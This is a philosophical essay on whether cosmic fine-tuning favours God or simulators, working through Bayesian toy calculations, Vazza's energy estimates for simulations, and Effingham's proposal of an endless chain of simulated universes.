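Anyone can raise the likelihood of a hypothesis by writing the evidence into it. The philosopher Tyler Hildebrand gives the example of a coin tossed ten times. There are 1,024 possible sequences of heads and tails, so whichever one comes up had a probability of about 0.1 per cent. Suppose a demon might have controlled the coin. If demons are as likely to want one sequence as another, the sequence is just as improbable with a demon as without one. A demon who wanted exactly this sequence would have made it certain. But there could equally be a demon for each of the other 1,023 sequences, so the prior probability of this particular demon is only 1/1,024 of the prior probability of any demon. In the table, the prior probability of any demon is one in a million.

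| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of the sequence | Prior × likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody interfered | Almost 1 | 1/1,024 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| A demon who might want any sequence | 1 in a million | 1/1,024 | About 1 in a billion |
| A demon who wants this sequence | About 1 in a billion | 1 | About 1 in a billion |

After the tosses, either demon is still a million times less probable than no demon.

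It would be different if we had reason to expect demons to prefer a particular outcome. If half of all demons want ten heads, ten heads in a row is about 512 times more probable with a demon than by chance. Adding a detail to a hypothesis therefore lowers its probability only a little if the original hypothesis already makes that detail likely.

Swinburne argues that a good being would probably want life. If so, adding the claim that God wants life to theism doesn't lower its prior probability very much. If a good God has a one-half probability of wanting life, for example, adding the claim halves the prior. Assuming that the creator is good may also lower the prior. Draper describes a rival to theism that he calls aesthetic deism, in which the creator has all of God's power and knowledge but cares more about beauty and a good story than about anyone's welfare. He thinks it is as probable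 as theism before any evidence, and better at explaining why the world contains so much struggle between good and evil. Swinburne would say that such a creator needs a bad desire to keep it from doing what is best, which makes the hypothesis more complicated. Draper answers that this is true only if knowing that something is good is enough to make someone want to do it.

The corresponding hypothesis about simulators is that they want life and want to invent a new physics for it. Donahue thinks the hypothesis needs both desires, because if the simulators shared our physics, the fine-tuning of their own universe would still need explaining. Even if their physics differed from ours and they wanted to simulate living things, he expects they would copy their own physics, which they would know can produce observers.

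Suppose that one in a hundred simulators with an unfamiliar physics want a universe with life, and that one in a hundred of those invent a new physics for it. The hypothesis that includes both conditions then has a ten-thousandth of the prior of the hypothesis that includes neither. This reduction hardly matters in a comparison with Barnes's 10⁻¹³⁶, but it matters a great deal in a comparison with God. If God and simulators started out equally probable, and adding the wish for life only halves the prior for God, then God is 5,000 times more probable than simulators who meet both conditions.

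Donahue says that such simulators both have a low prior and give fine-tuning a low likelihood. But the same two wishes should count against them only once, in either the prior or the likelihood. Without the wishes, the simulator hypothesis gives fine-tuning a likelihood of about one in 10,000. Adding them raises the likelihood to nearly 1 and makes the prior 10,000 times lower.

His separate reason for a low prior concerns our own computers. If we eventually run convincing simulations, we will have shown that a world with our physics can produce them. To learn anything similar about simulators who invent a new physics, we would have to invent one ourselves and use it in a simulation containing observers who could not tell they were in one. Video games often have their own physics, but it breaks down when a player looks closely.

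### Whether computers can count towards the prior

It is unclear whether our progress in computing should affect the prior at all. If life is to count as new evidence, we need an ur-prior, which ignores everything that implies life exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an ur-prior can still reflect a hypothesis's simplicity. But it seems to exclude both scripture and our progress in computing, since both imply that life exists.

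We would also have to set aside Bostrom's argument, which starts from civilisations at our stage, and Mizrahi's point that simulators fit what we know about ourselves and our technology. Monton applied the rule only to belief in God, and extending it to simulators is a further inference, but the reason for it is the same. If Bostrom's argument persuades somebody to give simulators a probability of 20 per cent, they cannot use that figure as their prior and then count life as further evidence, because that figure already depends on life existing.

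In Collins's more limited version, the reasoner is ignorant of only a few constants, but the problem remains because this reasoner still can't know that anyone has built a computer.

Defenders of simulators could reply that some of what we know about computing doesn't depend on knowing that life exists. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that a single machine can carry out any computation that other machines of the same general kind can. A reasoner who had never heard of life could follow the proof, and could also accept that if a universe contains intelligent life, somebody there will probably build computers. This gives simulators some support, but only to the extent that the reasoner already expects a base universe with life in it. Fine-tuning may make such a universe very improbable unless it has a designer.

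People who believe in simulators can also reply by adding evidence about computers after they have counted life as evidence, as Barnes lets theists do with scripture. But Bostrom's argument mainly supports simulators who copied the physics of their own universe. If it made those simulators a hundred times more probable relative to every other hypothesis, the odds between God and simulators who *chose* our constants would not change. Adding evidence about people may also help theists. Miller notes that once we know persons exist, one can argue that a personal God is no longer a new kind of thing.

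One could also treat life as background knowledge from the start, as White and Roberts do, and count only the discovery that the laws are stringent as evidence. Bostrom's argument and scripture can then go into the prior. But the evidence may be much weaker. In the earlier example with two sets of laws, stringent laws favoured a designer by a factor of about 250 at best, and they did not favour Weisberg's designer at all. With evidence this weak, the priors matter even when we compare a designer with chance.

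### Several rivals at once

Even if God is more probable than simulators, it doesn't follow that God probably exists. Donahue compares the usual fine-tuning argument to the case of a prosecutor who shows only that the defendant's guilt is more probable than the victim's suicide. The jury should not convict, because the death may have been an accident, or someone else may have killed the victim.

Donahue therefore compares God with three rivals besides simulators. Goff proposes that the universe has a mind and chose its own constants because life is valuable. John Leslie, known for the firing squad analogy, thinks that the universe exists simply because it is good that it exists. The philosopher Thomas Nagel suggests that some laws of nature are purposive and steer the universe towards life. Donahue argues that God explains fine-tuning better than any of the four.

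He admits that this may not be enough. If each of the four rivals has a posterior probability of 15 per cent, the probability that one of them is true is 60 per cent, which leaves at most 40 per cent for God. Even at 40 per cent, God would be more than twice as probable as any single rival but would still probably not exist.

Donahue hopes that the priors of the four rivals are low enough to prevent this, though he does not claim to have proved it. But low priors for the rivals are not enough if God's prior is low too. Suppose God has a prior of 1 per cent, each of the four rivals half a per cent, and a single undesigned universe 97 per cent. If life is equally probable given God or any of the rivals, and almost impossible in the undesigned universe, God's probability rises to 33 per cent and each rival's to about 17 per cent. Together the four rivals are twice as probable as God. God's probability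 would exceed one half only if their combined prior were lower than God's.

Miller's argument about exceptions might provide this advantage over limited gods, which Donahue leaves out of his comparison. It doesn't work against these four rivals, because none of them is just God with something missing. If Draper is right about aesthetic deism, and it and theism can't both be true, theism's probability is below one half even without counting the other rivals. Miller questions whether Draper is entitled to assume that the two are incompatible.

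Simulators have the same problem. In the example where God's probability came out at 33 per cent, the probability that simulators designed our universe is about 17 per cent.

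## What explains the simulators' own universe?

The priors for simulators in the examples so far, 1 per cent and half a per cent, were set without considering where simulators live. Simulators need a universe of their own, with matter they can make computers from. If that universe has to be fine-tuned too, anyone who uses simulators to explain our constants has a second set of constants to explain.

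### Donahue's dilemma

Donahue presents this as a dilemma. If the simulators' universe has physics like ours, the simulators might explain "local" fine-tuning, meaning the fine-tuning of the constants in our simulation. But "global" fine-tuning would remain unexplained, because their own universe would be just as unlikely to permit life.

If the simulators' physics doesn't need fine-tuning, the puzzle goes away. But so does most of the reason for believing in simulators, since we can learn little from our own computers about worlds with different physics. Donahue adds that nobody knows of any laws that allow life without fine-tuning, so there may be no such worlds.

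If the simulators' physics is like ours, it can explain why our universe is as it is, even if their physics is itself unexplained. In the same way, an original painting explains how a copy looks, even if nobody knows why the original looks that way. But the fine-tuning argument is about whether fine-tuning is evidence for simulators, and on that question the simulation hypothesis does less well.

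### A toy calculation

The following toy calculation, which is not Donahue's, leaves God out. In it, e is the probability that a base universe permits life by chance. If it does, s is the probability that we live in a simulation run by beings who evolved there, so 1 − s is the probability that we evolved there ourselves. In the table, s is 20 per cent, and e is either one half or Barnes's 10⁻¹³⁶.

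| Possibility | Formula | If e is 0.5 | If e is 10⁻¹³⁶ | In both cases, after counting life as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No life anywhere | 1 − e | 0.5 | Almost 1 | 0 |
| Life exists and we are unsimulated | e × (1 − s) | 0.4 | 8 × 10⁻¹³⁷ | 80 per cent |
| Life exists and beings who evolved in the base universe simulate us | e × s | 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻¹³⁷ | 20 per cent |

Our existence rules out the first row. The other two rows both contain e, so it cancels when we compare them. The probability that we are simulated is therefore 20 per cent, however finely tuned the base universe has to be. This means that fine-tuning doesn't support the hypothesis that we were simulated by beings who evolved in a universe that needs as much fine-tuning as ours. That hypothesis may still be probable, but only if s is large, and we would need reasoning like Bostrom's to show that it is. A multiverse, or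 a God who made the base universe, would raise e, but e would still cancel.

This is consistent with the enormous factors by which life favoured simulators in earlier examples. Life favours these simulators over an unsimulated universe by a factor of about 10¹³⁶, but their ur-prior is only 2 × 10⁻¹³⁷ because they can't exist unless the base universe permits life. The low prior offsets the large factor, and the result is 20 per cent again. A prior of 1 per cent is far too high for simulators of this kind.

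The calculation also helps theists answer Mizrahi. If all simulators evolved in universes as demanding as ours, the possibility of simulations doesn't raise the probability of life without God, which remains e. In the earlier table, where God had a prior of 10 per cent and the rest was divided between simulators and an undesigned universe, only the row where simulators have a prior of zero would then apply, and God's posterior would be almost 100 per cent.

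### Simulators from a universe with lax laws

The result changes if the base universe might have what White calls lax laws, which permit life with many different constants. Suppose there is one chance in a million that it does, and that life is then almost certain. Suppose also that there is one chance in 10,000 that its inhabitants make a simulated universe with stringent laws and people in it. (This was the earlier figure for simulators who both want life and invent a new physics for it.) The probability of such a simulation is then about 10⁻¹⁰. The probability that an unsimulated universe with laws like ours permits life is only 10⁻¹³⁶, so fine-tuning overwhelmingly favours simulators. These two probabilities would be equal only if the probability of lax laws were about 10⁻¹³².

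Donahue's objection to this kind of simulator therefore does little to help someone who thinks nobody designed our universe. It matters much more when comparing the simulators with God. If God has an even chance of making a universe like ours, God is 5 million times more probable than these simulators given a prior of one in a thousand, but 200 times less probable given a prior of one in a trillion.

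Lax laws would also weaken the evidence for God. Without God, the probability that life exists somewhere would be at least one in a million, and the probability of life under stringent laws would be about 10⁻¹⁰. The evidence for God would still be strong, but it could not overcome a prior probability of one in a trillion.

The main evidence against lax laws is Barnes's statement that nobody has found any. But a limited and unsystematic search can't justify a probability anywhere near as low as 10⁻¹³². Under a crude rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, the chance of success after n failures in a row is 1 in n + 2 on the next attempt. If physicists had examined a thousand sets of laws and found none that were lax, the chance that the next set was lax would still be about 1 in 1,000. The rule assumes that the next set resembles the ones already examined, which nobody can check for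 laws in general.

Barnes's figure of 10⁻¹³⁶ doesn't apply to the base universe either, because he derived it by treating our current equations as the ultimate laws. In a simulation, those equations would not be the ultimate laws, and only his Big Question would remain. People who believe in simulators therefore don't have to accept that figure, but they have no figure to replace it.

The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented in 1970, suggests what laws without constants might look like. It is a grid of squares, each of which is "alive" or "dead" at the next step depending on how many of its eight neighbours are alive now. The game has no constants to adjust, yet people have built general-purpose computers out of its patterns. It is not quite a counterexample to Barnes, because nobody has seen anything like an organism evolve in it. Conway also tried many rules before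 he found one with such interesting behaviour, so the rule may be fine-tuned even though there are no constants.

Donahue's dilemma also leaves out physics that needs some tuning, but less than ours. Suppose the base universe had one chance in 10²⁰ of permitting life. That would be fine-tuning by any ordinary standard, but life there would be 10¹¹⁶ times more probable than it is here on Barnes's figure. Simulators from such a universe would explain our universe's fine-tuning much better than chance does, as long as that kind of physics, and their interest in simulating physics like ours, weren't too improbable.

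### Computers in a universe like ours

Simulators with our physics would also need enough energy to run their simulation, and *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (Vazza, 2025) estimates how much. A region's size and the energy inside it limit how much information it can hold. Erasing one bit of information also takes a minimum amount of energy, which is lower at lower temperatures. Vazza assumes a computer at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the present temperature of the radiation left over from the early universe.

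| What the simulators compute | Bits | Minimum energy to encode them | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| The observable universe in full detail | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | 9 × 10¹⁰¹ joules | About 3 × 10³⁰ times all the energy in the observable universe |
| The Earth in full detail | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ | 3 × 10⁵² joules | The mass of about 170,000 Suns, converted into energy |
| The Earth in details of about 10⁻²³ metres | 1.65 × 10⁵¹ | 4 × 10²⁸ joules | What the Sun radiates in about two minutes |

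Full detail means detail down to the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres. The coarser Earth is still detailed enough to reproduce the most energetic neutrinos, particles that pass through the planet before physicists detect them. An advanced civilisation could store this version but couldn't run it. The simulation would have to advance in steps of about 4 × 10⁻³² seconds, and even a computer made from a black hole, the fastest that physics allows, would need more than a million years to compute one simulated second. Vazza argues that parallel processing and quantum computers wouldn't help, because the estimate already assumes the greatest possible speed.

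These results depend heavily on how much detail the simulators need. If they could use steps of 10⁻²⁰ seconds, roughly the shortest time anyone has measured in a laboratory, one simulated second would take no more than a few hours to compute. The computer might still use as much power as a quasar, the very bright centre of a distant galaxy, emits. The information figures are also upper limits on what a region can hold. Vazza acknowledges that the large-scale pattern of galaxies can be described statistically with only 10¹⁶ or 10¹⁷ bits.

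Edge and Brown (2026) published a commentary on Vazza's paper in the same journal, *Frontiers in Physics*. The accompanying essay, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, objects that Bostrom's simulators need to simulate only people's experiences. A video game doesn't compute the molecules in its walls, and simulators could likewise fill in an electron only when somebody looks for one. The essay quotes Bostrom as saying that critics who assume a fully comprehensive simulation "miss the point". Vazza had already argued that simulating many people who share a world and do experiments in it will soon require a detailed model of the Earth. But he also allows that simulators could give astronomers fake data about the sky, and it is hard to see why they couldn't fake neutrino readings as well.

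This reply works for Bostrom's simulators, but it does much less to support simulators as an explanation of fine-tuning. If a simulation is full of shortcuts, the people in it don't owe their existence to the constants. Simulators need the right constants if they let a whole universe develop from them, but then they can't take many shortcuts. Vazza's formulas imply that computing the observable universe even at the coarser resolution would take about 6 million times the energy it contains. So if the simulators chose our constants to let life develop, they probably don't share our physics.

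Vazza also looked for universes in which the coarser Earth would be easy to simulate. A computer generated a million universes at random, letting six numbers, including the strength of gravity and the mass of the proton, vary over 20 powers of ten. To pass, a universe had to run the simulation in real time on roughly the power of a nuclear reactor, adjusted for its own scales. Some universes passed, but their constants differed from ours by orders of magnitude. (Some of the six numbers, such as the speed of light, only fix the units, so the universes varied less than this suggests.)

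Vazza assumes for the sake of argument that intelligent life can arise in all of these universes with different constants. Physicists who have calculated the effects of varying the constants would expect most such universes to be lifeless. So if the simulators' universe has our laws but very different constants, its fine-tuning may be no easier to explain than ours. The simulation hypothesis is a more promising explanation of fine-tuning if the simulators' universe has different laws.

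### Who designed God?

If theists can ask what explains the simulators' universe, others can ask who designed God. In Hume's *Dialogues*, Philo argues that if the order in the material world needs a mind to explain it, the order in that mind needs an explanation too, and so on without end. He thinks we would do better never to look beyond the material world. Cleanthes replies that in ordinary life we can identify something's cause without knowing what caused that cause. Archaeologists who dig up a pot, for instance, can infer a potter without knowing anything about the potter's parents.

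Cleanthes is right about potters, but an unexplained cause is a problem for an argument from evidence when the cause is improbable for the same reason as the thing it is supposed to explain. Simulators who evolved in a universe like ours raise this problem because their prior probability contains e. To avoid it, theists have to show that God's prior doesn't contain a similar number.

One common answer is that God exists necessarily, meaning God could not have failed to exist. God's existence would then not be a lucky accident, but this doesn't settle how probable it is that God exists. Mathematical truths are also necessary, yet a mathematician who hasn't seen a proof of a conjecture may reasonably think it has an even chance of being true. Someone who isn't sure whether a necessary God exists is in the same position.

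The other answer is that God is simple and has no constants that could have had different values. This depends on what simplicity is, and *Tegmark's Mathematical Universe Defeats Most Proofs Of God's Existence*, an essay on the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, points out that theists may need an objective definition of it. Theists don't need to win the whole argument, though, because a critic who thinks God's mind would be complicated has a reason to give God a low prior, but not necessarily one around 10⁻¹³⁶, which is what it would take to cancel Barnes's evidence. The fine-tuning calculation itself gives a number that small for the simulators, but it is hard to see where one would come from for God.

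Simulators who evolved are not plausibly necessary or simple, but one could claim that their universe is. Claiming that the base universe exists necessarily, with exactly the laws it has, doesn't help the simulation hypothesis much, because one could make the same claim about our universe and leave out the simulators. Appealing to simplicity is more promising. A base universe with short laws and no constants might be as good a place to end the explanation as God is, though it would also have to produce people interested in universes like ours. Steinhart's infinite computer would also end the series of simulators, but it needs explaining at least as much as God does.

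### Simulations all the way up

An atheist might deny that there is an unsimulated universe. Effingham (2023) proposed this in *Simulations all the way up*, a talk at the University of York, for atheists who find the fine-tuning argument worrying or compelling. Effingham agrees with Donahue that merely living in a simulation doesn't help these atheists, because the same reasoning applies to the unsimulated universe, even though we know hardly anything about it. But if there were an infinite chain of simulations, each running inside another, there would be no unsimulated universe.

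Effingham argues that it is appropriate to treat such a chain as possible in a debate with theists, and that fine-tuning then gives the atheist good reason to think the chain very probable. The later paper, *Simulations all the way up!* (2026), relies on a simulation argument with an especially weak conclusion.

A weak conclusion could be enough. Suppose an atheist starts by giving an endless chain of simulators a probability of only one in 10⁵⁰. If the chain exists, life is certain, because the chain requires life at every level. In a single undesigned universe, the probability of life is 10⁻¹³⁶. If these are the only two possibilities, the existence of life should make the atheist almost certain that the chain exists. The toy calculation doesn't apply here, because it assumed that some universe got its constants by chance, and in an endless chain none does.

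Philosophers disagree about whether explaining every universe in the chain explains the chain itself. Hume gives the classic argument that it does. His character Cleanthes says that if he told you the cause of each particle in a collection of twenty, it would be unreasonable to then ask for the cause of the whole twenty. Steinhart sides with Leibniz, who used the example of an endless series of copied books to argue that explaining each member doesn't explain the series.

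Cleanthes is more convincing when the causes lie outside the collection. If twenty people are in a room and each came for a different reason, nothing about the group is left to explain. But in an endless chain, the cause of each universe is another member of the chain. Suppose every civilisation copies the constants of its own universe. The strong nuclear force then has a strength of 0.007 in our universe because it has that strength in the next one up, and so on, and nothing explains why the number is 0.007 throughout. If every civilisation chooses its constants freely, this question goes away, but that still doesn't explain why there is an endless chain of simulators rather than a single lifeless universe.

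Philosophers also disagree about whether reality can lack a foundation. In *Circular Paths and Infinite Descent*, a guide to the debate, Leuenberger asks whether people who believe in a foundation must deny that relations such as causation, or that of a part to a whole, can go on forever. Many people who can accept a past without a beginning find it harder to accept endless dependence in the present. Unlike a child, who can outlive its parents, a simulated universe stops when somebody switches off the computer. In Effingham's chain, every universe would depend in this way on infinitely many others.

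### How finite computers could support endless levels

In *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, the philosopher Keith Raymond Harris considers what happens when simulated people run simulations of their own. If every civilisation runs 1,000 simulations, there are 1,000 simulated worlds one level below the base universe, a million at the second level and a billion at the third. If there are only three levels, 99.9 per cent of simulated worlds are at the third. Computing errors probably become more common further from the base, but there may be so many more worlds there that they still include most of the worlds without visible errors. Harris concludes that if we are simulated, we have no reason to think we are near the base.

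The computers in the base universe ultimately run every nested simulation, so if their resources are finite, they can support only so many levels. One simulation too many might lead the people in charge to shut everything down. Harris argues that civilisations that don't know whether they are in the base universe would be wise not to simulate conscious people. Even if their own simulation is harmless, the people in it may start simulations that are not. Harris expects advanced civilisations to recognise this danger and most of them to abstain as a result.

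The warning partly undermines itself, because if everyone followed it there would be no simulations and nothing to fear. Harris notes that the philosopher Preston Greene has emphasised this instability. But the warning is still awkward for Effingham, whose chain needs a civilisation at every level that runs simulations despite it.

The limit on resources is less of a problem for an endless chain than it seems, because Harris derives the limit from finite computers in the base universe, and an endless chain has no base universe. Every computer in the chain can be finite if each is more powerful than the one it simulates, just as every whole number is finite although there is no largest one.

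The universes higher up would have to be very unlike ours, however. If they all had our physics and simulated the Earth at Vazza's coarser resolution, one second here would take more than a million years to simulate in the universe above ours. One level further up, simulating those million years would take over a billion times the present age of our universe. To avoid such delays, the simulators at each level would need physics that allowed much faster computers than those possible in the level below, or they would have to simulate far less.

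Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, shows that endless levels of simulation are consistent with computer science. Wolpert proves that a universe can simulate itself exactly if it has two properties. A Turing machine, a standard idealised computer, can calculate everything that anyone could measure in the universe, and the universe contains a computer that can do any calculation a Turing machine can. The simulation then includes the computer, which runs another simulation of the same universe, and so on without end.

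A finite computer can do this because each copy starts at least one step after the one that contains it, so only finitely many have started at any given time. The computer does need memory that its owners can keep extending. Wolpert considers only what is mathematically possible. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) holds that physical limits on prediction would stop a simulation from exactly matching how part of the simulators' own universe develops.

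Wolpert's levels also can't supply the further universes that Effingham needs above every simulator, because they lie inside a universe that already has a computer. Nor would self-simulation explain why the constants permit life, since every copy has the same constants and nobody chose them. This is so even if a universe that simulates itself doesn't need a base, as someone might conclude from Wolpert's claim that it would be meaningless to ask which of the identical copies is the real one.

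### What prior an endless chain deserves

An endless chain of simulators requires infinitely many civilisations, each with simulators above it. If each civilisation independently had a 99.9 per cent chance of having simulators above it, the probability that the chain reached 10,000 levels would be about 1 in 22,000, and the probability that it never ended would be zero. An endless chain can have a prior probability above zero only if its links are not independent, for example if some general principle makes every universe a simulation.

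A defender could borrow Miller's argument about exceptions. "Every universe is simulated" has no exceptions, while "every universe is simulated except one" sounds like the law that all protons except one have the same charge. But physicists have examined a great many protons, and nobody has found that even one universe is simulated. The exception also has an obvious reason, since computers need something to run on.

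An endless chain of simulators might overcome a fairly low prior if the only alternative were a single undesigned universe, but there are other alternatives. Suppose an atheist gives a multiverse a prior of one in a thousand, God one in a trillion and an endless chain one in 10⁵⁰, and thinks life is about equally probable under each. Given that life exists, this atheist should be almost certain of the multiverse. If the atheist then becomes convinced that White is right about the inverse gambler's fallacy and drops the multiverse, God becomes almost certain, and the chain's probability is still only about one in 10³⁸.

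Fine-tuning can therefore lead an atheist to Effingham's conclusion only if the chain starts out more probable than God, and more probable than simulators in a universe with lax laws. A simulation argument like Bostrom's could give only limited help with this, because it would support the claim that some universes are simulated, which is much weaker than the claim that all of them are. It also couldn't count towards an ur-prior.
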